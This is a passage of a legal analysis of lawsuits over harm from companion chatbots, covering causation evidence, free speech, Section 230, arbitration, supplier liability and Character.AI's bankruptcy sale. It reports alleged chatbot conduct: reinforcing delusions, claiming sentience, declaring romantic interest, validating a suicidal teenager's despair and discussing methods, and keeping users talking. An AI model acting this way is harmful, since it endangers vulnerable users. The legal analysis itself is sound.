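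Studies that follow people over time can show which came first, the distress or the heavy use. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with worse mental health became more dependent on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed about 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Lonelier people turned to chatbots for company, and those who did so later felt more isolated. The first study favors the defense. The second is more relevant because it measured companionship rather than AI use in general, but neither can rule out that some other change in people's lives explains the results.

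Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They surveyed each person only once, so depression may have led to the use.

The evidence on delusions consists mostly of individual cases. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. This shows that clinicians see the problem, but not whether these patients would have been better off without a chatbot, or how common the problem is, since clinicians seldom ask about chatbots.

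Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat log, the chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. A defense lawyer would begin by pointing out that she had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and had barely slept, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

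Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Messages declaring romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, were much more common in long conversations. The researchers could not tell whether such messages kept people talking or whether people who talked longer received more of them.

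### What an expert could tell the jury

Jurors will hear about this research only through experts, and the judge decides which opinions are reliable enough to admit. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), one of the Bendectin cases, and Florida now does too. Under *Daubert*, the judge considers whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has passed peer review, how often it errs, and whether the field accepts it. California judges follow *Sargon* and exclude speculative opinions.

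When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges applied California's standard of proof and asked for evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. If a product multiplies a risk by *R*, it caused roughly (*R* − 1) ÷ *R* of the cases among its users. A doubling gives 50%. The 30% increase that Perlis and colleagues found would give about 23%, even if AI use caused the whole increase, so a plaintiff who relied only on such a number would lose.

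Plaintiffs can add evidence about the individual. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, a California appeal court held that an expert need not exclude every other conceivable cause, only those that the evidence supports. A court would probably exclude an expert who relied on case reports to say that "ChatGPT causes suicide" under *Sargon*. A psychiatrist who had read all of Owen's chats, interviewed him, checked his school and medical records, and compared his condition before and after he began using Tern would have a good chance of being allowed to testify that it contributed to his injury. She would have to address his depression and his parents' separation, because those causes are plainly in the evidence.

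Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects the defense to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), he compares this with the long debate about whether cannabis causes psychosis. The timing of the chats can help settle this in a particular case. The defense has more support if a user's delusions appear first in his own messages and the chatbot only agrees, while the plaintiff has more if the chatbot introduces the idea and the user resists for a week before accepting it. It also matters whether the symptoms faded when the person stopped using the chatbot and came back when he resumed.

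Mathias Habib's father told KQED that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. One of Mathias's paintings has a similar message on the back. An expert could compare the dates of the painting and the chats. If the phrase appeared first in ChatGPT's messages, that would be good evidence that the chatbot influenced him, though it would not by itself show what caused his death.

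### The Los Angeles social media trial

*K.G.M. v. Meta* is the closest any jury has come to these questions. The plaintiff, a young woman called Kaley in court, said she had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine, and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. Meta said her troubles came from her home life. In a statement after the verdict, it said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Newsday reported that YouTube said she had spent about a minute a day on its short videos.

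The jury did not have to find that the platforms were the only cause, or even the main one. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
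4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have warned?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury form has no question about whether social media can cause depression in general, or whether K.G.M. was addicted. Judge Kuhl had allowed the plaintiff's experts to testify, including the Stanford addiction psychiatrist Anna Lembke, and left the jury to weigh their testimony. A jury in a ChatGPT case would probably get a similar form, with extra questions about defects if Judge Schulman keeps the strict liability claims.

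Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days before answering yes to every question. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to NBC News' *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark lawsuit*. YouTube's evidence of low use apparently did not persuade them that its part was trivial.

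Plaintiffs suing over companion chatbots have some advantages over K.G.M. in proving causation. Adam Raine allegedly spent hours a day on ChatGPT, and jurors could read what it told him, whereas K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove the effect of features such as endless scrolling. But K.G.M. survived and could testify, while jurors in Raine's case would have to decide whether he would have died anyway.

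MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict. She also denied them a new trial (Sunil (2026), in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). They appealed in July, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), so a higher court may still decide how much proof of causation such a case needs.

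A second Los Angeles trial, with plaintiffs aged 18 and 16, would have tested the same issues. Before it began, the parties argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Chatbot companies will want to present similar evidence of other causes, and families will object that it mainly prejudices jurors against grieving parents. Meta settled with the older plaintiff during jury selection (MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026)). Snap settled with both plaintiffs in November 2026, which ended the trial before any evidence was presented (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

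## Do free-speech law, Section 230 or the terms of service block the claims?

A family that can prove fault and causation still loses if some other rule bars the suit. A chatbot company can try to invoke the First Amendment, Section 230, the contract the user accepted, or any federal law that displaces state tort law. Most of the argument so far has been about the First Amendment.

### The right to receive a chatbot's words

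A company can raise the First Amendment as a defense to a negligence or product claim, even when the plaintiff is a private person such as a grieving parent. The First Amendment restrains the government, but in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court treated an award of damages for speech as an exercise of state power. An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement, and the Court held that the Constitution limits such awards even when one private party sues another.

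Character Technologies raised a free-speech defense when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) describes two of its arguments. First, the company said that Garcia was attacking expressive content, which the Constitution presumptively protects from tort liability unless it falls into a narrow category such as incitement or obscenity. Second, it said that users have a right to receive the Characters' words, and that the changes Garcia wanted would make the Characters less engaging and lifelike. Calvert notes that the second argument lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

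Courts have rejected similar suits over older media for decades. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal judge in Florida refused to hold television networks liable to a boy who blamed his violent crime on an addiction to violent programs. A decade later, a mother who blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide lost her suit. In *McCollum*, the case about Ozzy Osbourne's records, the California court relied on both the First Amendment and foreseeability. It held that the songs would lose protection as incitement only if Osbourne had aimed them at causing listeners' imminent suicide and they were likely to succeed. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes a recent suit over a Netflix series about a teenager's suicide. The family blamed the algorithm that had recommended the series to vulnerable children, and the court answered, "Without the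 content, there would be no claim."

Plaintiffs can cite a California precedent, *Weirum*, the case about the radio station's contest. The station also pleaded free speech, and the state Supreme Court rejected the defense in a few lines because the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The *McCollum* court distinguished *Weirum* because the disc jockey had been urging listeners on live, while Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier. A chatbot's live replies are closer to the disc jockey's broadcasts. But the contest invited every listener to do something dangerous, and most of a companion chatbot's messages contain no such invitation.

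Two criminal cases about people who encouraged suicides may be closer still. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a young woman's free-speech defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, by text and telephone. The Minnesota Supreme Court protected speech more in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), striking down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but letting the state punish anyone who assists one, even through words alone. Neither decision binds a court in California or Florida. If Judge Schulman followed Minnesota, the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about methods would be more likely to survive than their allegation that it validated his despair.

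### What Judge Conway decided

Judge Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court allowed in 1976 to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the vendor could not serve. The company still had to show that the Characters' replies were speech, and "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that they were.

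The company had compared its Characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games. Judge Conway thought it had asserted this similarity without explaining it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

Judge Conway took more guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority treated a company's choices about which posts to show as expression. Barrett agreed, but asked whether any human being would have made an expressive choice if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to work out which posts were hateful. She did not answer the question. Judge Conway thought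 that Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's example.

Judge Conway left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, and Character Technologies could have raised the question again at summary judgment if the case had not settled. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, overstates the ruling when it summarizes it as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech.

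### The case against the ruling

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that arranging words into an intelligible message is the essence of speech, whoever's rights are at stake. FIRE says developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it writes what they want, and users shape each reply with their messages. It also points out that Barrett wrote only for herself and suggested only that the answer "might" be different for AI. FIRE warns that if output were not speech, the government could ban chatbots from criticizing officials.

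Calvert makes a narrower objection in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Barrett was discussing software that sorts or removes other people's posts, but a Character generates new text. Her doubts were also about the editor's rights, while Character Technologies was relying on its readers' rights.

Eric Goldman wrote on his blog that it is "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong" to doubt that words strung together are speech. He thought the real uncertainty was who the speaker is. But he was uneasy about celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and then harmed himself.

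Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* presents the opposing view that a language model's output is not speech, because the model combines words by probability and has no intention to communicate. This view draws on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, which Garcia's complaint also quotes.

The critics are probably right that the First Amendment applies. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. A reader's right need not depend on the author's rights, so a chatbot's lack of intention may not matter.

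A ruling that chatbot output is speech would not end the lawsuits, because people can sue over many kinds of speech. FIRE itself argues that a chatbot could not defame anyone if its output were not speech. That argument also helps plaintiffs, since a company can be liable for defamatory speech. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault by its Bard chatbot, and said that the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). However, courts have settled rules about how much fault the Constitution requires for defamation, but no comparable rules for a conversation that contributes to a suicide.

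### Protected replies, unprotected design

A judge could also assume that a chatbot's replies are speech and still let claims about the app's design go ahead. Judge Kuhl did something similar in the social media cases in 2023, when she held that the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claim. This approach depends on separating design from content, a distinction that also matters in deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

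Goldman calls that line illusory because an app's design is part of its maker's expression. He prefers *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims over allegedly addictive video games. The plaintiffs argued that the makers could have fixed the addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared requiring such a fix to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers.

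The comparison is awkward for Owen's mother because Tern's hint, when Owen said goodnight, that it had something to tell him was a cliffhanger. She could answer that Owen had told Tern he saw no point in going on, and a novelist would not know that about a reader. But that answer makes her complaint depend on what Tern wrote to him, not just on how its makers designed it. Her safer claims concern what the company did outside the replies, such as ignoring warning signs or never offering a parent an alert.

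Goldman also argued in May 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with large amounts of sexual material. His argument is now weak for chatbots that offer sexual role-play, but it remains open for those that don't.

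A duty to warn raises a different problem because it forces the company to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their own products, so a required notice that Tern's crisis message may fail in long chats should survive a free-speech challenge.

Tone would protect what an AI system expresses but not what it does, such as breaking into a computer. On that view, nearly all companion conversations are protected. He compares a chatbot to a stranger giving advice and cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a man who had taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench owed him no duty. But the court relied on the visitor being an adult with full mental faculties. Adam Raine was sixteen, and Joseph Ceccanti, who was allegedly delusional, may not have been able to weigh what he read.

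A federal court in Florida may be the next to rule on the free-speech defense. In October 2026, the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) helps her. In that case, the federal appeals court that covers Florida upheld damages against a magazine for printing a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. But the danger was clear from the advertisement itself, whereas OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

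### Is a chatbot's reply someone else's content?

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a man posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue him but not Meta.

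Section 230's protection is broad when a human user wrote the harmful material. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case in which one man had created all the material that reached a girl. The court dismissed claims for negligence, design defect and failure to warn because each was really about letting his content circulate.

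A chatbot's reply is hard to call another person's content because the company's own model wrote it. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not cover such text. A company could respond that its model only remixes what other people wrote in the training data. An article in the Daily Journal counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across.

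The company's better argument is that users supply part of the content, since they write the prompts and, on Character.AI, can create their own Characters. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website had no immunity for questions it made users answer about their sex and children, but was immune for whatever they typed into an open comment box. By that reasoning, if a user defines a Character as a poet who admires death, Character Technologies might be immune for the definition but not for what its model writes in the poet's voice. Garcia alleged that even custom Characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

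Recent rulings about other AI tools favor plaintiffs. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a judge let claims over online advertisements proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) emphasizes that the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss and that the ruling does not bind other courts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes *Bouck* and *Forrest v. Meta* as signs that judges are growing reluctant to dismiss cases under Section 230 when plaintiffs say AI tools contributed materially to the content. The firm represented a defendant in *Garcia*, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the trend. Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) reports a similar ruling against LiveRamp, which ran a marketplace for files on people.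 Goldman dislikes the idea that a company loses immunity by "shaping" content.

Judge Conway did not list Section 230 among the main defenses in *Garcia*, perhaps because it conflicts with a free-speech defense. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, so a company can hardly invoke it for replies that it calls its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court refused immunity for TikTok's recommendations for roughly this reason. Relying on users' free-speech rights avoids some of the conflict, and Goldman suspects that Character Technologies chose that argument partly to avoid admitting that it was a publisher.

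In the Florida State University litigation, a victim's family argues that OpenAI is itself the content provider, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Senator Hawley tried to pass a bill denying AI companies Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, Fortune (2025) reports. A lawyer told the magazine that courts would stretch Section 230 as far as possible to protect platforms, but rulings on AI tools since then suggest otherwise.

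### The contract the user accepted

Chatbot companies' terms of service often contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a jury. Arbitration usually keeps the evidence and the outcome confidential. OpenAI's terms for American consumers include an arbitration clause.

The terms of service are a weak defense against a teenager. Under section 6710 of California's Family Code, a minor can cancel most contracts before turning eighteen or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel instead, so Adam Raine's parents could do so. Formal notice may not be necessary. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a restaurant worker had signed an arbitration agreement at sixteen, and a California appeal court held that she canceled it by filing her lawsuit.

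A minor cannot always cancel an inconvenient clause and keep the rest of the contract. Some federal judges have held teenagers to a website's terms because they kept using the site, so Owen's mother would be wise to close his Tern account before she sues. The wording of the clause also matters. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an arbitrator, not a judge, had to decide whether a girl could get out of Snapchat's terms because she was a minor.

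Adults cannot cancel the terms on grounds of age, though their estates may argue that they were too ill to understand what they accepted. After a death, the user's arbitration agreement normally covers the survival claim, but California courts generally do not apply it to a wrongful death claim by relatives who never signed it. Florida's Supreme Court held the opposite in *Laizure v. Avante at Leesburg* (2013), a nursing home case. Bystanders, such as shooting victims, usually have no contract with the company.

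The terms may also limit damages. OpenAI's cap has been $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Under such a cap, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and Owen, who used Tern for free, would get $100 instead of several hundred thousand dollars. California courts are unlikely to enforce such a cap in a serious injury case. Section 1668 of the Civil Code voids contract terms that excuse fraud, willful injury or violations of law, and the state Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this covers caps on damages for willful injury. Makers also cannot use contract terms to avoid strict liability to consumers for physical injuries. A cap might have more effect on an adult's claim for ordinary negligence, particularly if the court treats the chatbot as a service.

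Families have still had to argue about such terms. A Texas mother testifying to the Senate as Jane Doe in September 2025 said Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at fifteen. She said the company had also claimed that the terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied offering her $100 or asserting that limit in her case.

A chatbot's rules of use do not bar a suit by themselves, though a jury may count breaking them as the user's own fault. Disclaimers can help the company more. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was embezzling money. OpenAI cited its terms of use, which warned that ChatGPT makes up facts (Ballard Spahr (2024)), and it won summary judgment in May 2025, partly because of its warnings, according to Quinn Emanuel. But the ABA Journal reports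 that the journalist had seen the disclaimers and established within about an hour and a half that the story was false. That case differs from one in which a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot about his feelings, because the teenager has no comparable claim to check.

### Could Congress displace state tort law?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could end many of these suits. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill failed later in the year. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override such laws, except those protecting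 children. An executive order cannot abolish a state's negligence law, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding state negligence law for AI.

The House's moratorium would have exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable systems, so it probably would not have blocked ordinary negligence claims. SB 243, which was written specifically for chatbots, was at much greater risk of being blocked. While the proposal was pending, Goldman thought its effect on suits like *Garcia* would depend on the final wording.

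The Supreme Court has reached opposite results on small differences in wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued over a boat engine whose propeller had killed his wife. The federal boating statute displaced any state "law or regulation", and the Court held that this phrase did not include ordinary tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery. The medical device statute displaced state "requirements", which the Court read to include tort duties, so his claims failed.

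A clause that expressly preserves tort suits would help families but might not be enough. The federal car-safety law had one, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a future federal rule gave chatbot companies a similar choice of safeguards, they could make the same argument.

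## Who else can be liable, and what if the company is bankrupt?

A family that overcomes every defense still needs a defendant who can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months after agreeing to settle the suits over underage users, so later plaintiffs may seek compensation from the companies that supplied its technology, the people who ran it, and its insurers.

### Google as the maker of a component

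Google argued in *Garcia* that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. The plaintiff replied that Google had made part of it. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, like a tire that bursts on a new car. The maker can also be liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration makes the product defective.

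Judge Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, ruled in May 2025 that Garcia had alleged enough on this theory. The claim would have failed if Garcia had meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But she also alleged that the app's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property to it.

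On substantial participation, the judge relied on a May 2023 cloud computing partnership under which Google supplied specialized chips. According to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without them. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with Saturn. That was not enough for substantial participation, because most components are designed to work inside something else.

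That contrast can be challenged. Renting out chips seems to give a company less influence over a design than planning a car's seats with the carmaker does. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google's engineers helped shape the features she called defective, especially the Characters' humanlike manner.

### Aiding and abetting

Garcia's second theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies commit a tort. She had to allege that a tort occurred, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google substantially assisted it. Carelessly missing warning signs does not count as knowledge, so a bank that overlooks odd transactions has not aided a fraud. In an earlier case, however, a bank whose own investigator had examined a swindler's accounts could be liable.

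Judge Conway found the allegation of knowledge plausible because Google's internal reports had described dangers in LaMDA. This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning. The bank's investigator had looked at the swindler, whereas Google's reports concerned its own model. Google could have known that LaMDA could mislead people without knowing that another company was selling a defective app to teenagers.

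In deciding whether Google had assisted Character Technologies, Judge Conway had to distinguish *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the companies had treated the group like any other user. She thought Google's cloud services were different because only sophisticated customers could get them and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies.

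Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal came just over five months after Sewell died, so it cannot have assisted the conduct that allegedly harmed him, but the 2023 partnership could have. Google joined the settlement, so no jury considered either theory.

### Other suppliers

Suppose the makers of Tern, the invented assistant that Owen used, rent its language model from a larger company. California's rule on components resembles Florida's. *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) concerned valves on a warship that other firms had fitted with asbestos parts. The state Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. For aiding and abetting, a California appeal court has required actual knowledge of the specific wrong.

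The ratings in the table are predictions, since no court has yet decided such a case on the evidence.

| What the supplier does | Component claim | Aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes research that the app's makers imitate | Very weak | Very weak |
| Rents out standard cloud computing | Weak | Weak under *Taamneh* |
| Supplies a general model on standard terms | Moderate if the model itself is unsafe with users in crisis | Weak without knowledge of what the app does |
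| Fine-tunes a model (trains it further) to act as the app's companions | Strong if that training causes the harm | Moderate |
| Learns that the app is harming children and keeps supplying it | Depends on its part in the design | Strong |

A company that releases a model for anyone to download falls between the first and third rows. Unlike a company that only publishes research, it has supplied a component, but it may never learn who uses the model or how.

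Supplier liability matters most when the app's maker cannot pay. Suppose Owen's damages are $1,000,000, including $200,000 in medical costs, and the jury assigns 45% of the fault to Tern's makers, 15% to the supplier, 25% to Owen and 15% to his father. If Tern's makers are bankrupt, the supplier would owe $270,000 in a California negligence case, which is $150,000 for medical costs (after subtracting Owen's 25%) plus 15% of the other $800,000. In strict liability it could owe $630,000, because California makes companies in the same chain of distribution liable for each other's shares. In Florida, where each defendant pays only its own share, it would owe $150,000.

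### Founders and chief executives

Garcia also sued Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but she first had to show that a Florida court had power over them. She conceded that neither Florida's jurisdiction statute nor the Constitution's due process rules gave it that power directly. Florida courts generally cannot hear suits against out-of-state officers for work they did elsewhere on the company's behalf.

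She argued instead that Character Technologies was the founders' alter ego. To succeed, she would have to prove that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form fraudulently or improperly, and that this misuse caused the injury. Her complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but it alleged that the founders had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules and had left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. Judge Conway thought these allegations "conceivably could support" the theory and allowed time to gather evidence, but she did not decide that the founders were liable, or even that she had jurisdiction over them.

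The alter-ego theory is hard to prove because owning and running a startup is an ordinary use of a corporation. Where jurisdiction is not in doubt, a simpler argument is that corporate officers are liable for torts they personally commit. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a California condominium association ordered a resident to disconnect the outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. An intruder attacked her that night. The state Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally because they allegedly knew of the danger and made the decision themselves.

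The Raines' claim against Sam Altman fits this rule better than it fits an alter-ego theory. They allege that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Even if discovery supports this, they would still have to link the lost testing time to Adam's death. A chief executive would have a good defense if others had made the decision.

State officials can also sue individuals. The Kentucky Attorney General's 2026 complaint against Character Technologies names both founders. One of them, Shazeer, now works at OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

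### What the bankruptcy means for injury claims

Character Technologies filed on October 12, 2026 for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The case is therefore weak evidence that tort suits bankrupt chatbot companies.

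A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. This automatic stay normally does not protect other defendants, so a family could continue its suit against Google or the founders. The stay can also hold up both sides after a case has been decided. For example, the owner of a Colorado amusement park had to ask a bankruptcy judge for permission to appeal a $116 million wrongful death judgment against it (Geoghegan (2026), in *Theme Park Urges Lift Of Ch. 11 Stay To Appeal $116M Verdict*).

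Injured people file claims in the bankruptcy, but they are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy. Suppose Tern's makers went bankrupt and sold everything for $45 million, with $20 million owed to a secured lender, $5 million in bankruptcy costs and $100 million in unsecured claims. Unsecured creditors would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so Owen would get $126,000 of his $630,000 award. He could still have a jury decide the value of his claim, because federal law preserves that right for injury and death cases.

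The families who settled with Character Technologies may be in a better position. In January 2026, the parties to the Texas suit told the court that the deal would probably resolve similar cases everywhere, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). *Garcia* was dismissed in October 2026, according to Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026), which suggests that the parties had completed the settlement, but its terms are largely secret. If the company still owed a family money when it filed for bankruptcy, the family would probably have to claim alongside the other creditors. If the company had paid a family within the 90 days before filing, the bankruptcy estate might try to recover the payment, though it generally could not recover money that came from Google or an insurer.

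State enforcement can continue despite the stay. Kentucky may still seek an order changing how the app treats children, but it would have to collect any money judgment through the bankruptcy.

### Selling the app without its liabilities

Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2, the company announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company, bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its models, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets. Cash makes up $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in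 bankruptcy auction* (2026). Judge Brendan Shannon had not approved either sale by December 5, and the hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

Outside bankruptcy, a buyer sometimes inherits liability. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder whose manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable because it had continued making the same ladders. A free-and-clear sale in bankruptcy is meant to prevent such claims. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November called for the court to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

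That protection may not cover people who had no chance to object. General Motors sold its main business free and clear in 2009, and years later owners learned that some of its cars had a dangerous ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the sale order against many of those owners because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not properly notified them. A former Character.AI user who first connects an injury to the app in 2027 could try the same argument.

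The new owner will also be responsible for its own conduct. It would be buying a platform with a long public record of alleged harm, so it could hardly argue that a later injury was unforeseeable.

### The chats of 21 million accounts

The proposed sale also included users' private conversations. On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The states reserved the right to object later. The early November draft of the sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for user data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

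The coalition, by then 42 strong, objected formally that month. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the coalition asked the court to:

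- reject the proposed sale terms, under which the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it;
- reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder and refuse it a $350,000 fee if someone else won;
- keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale;
- impose conditions that protect users.

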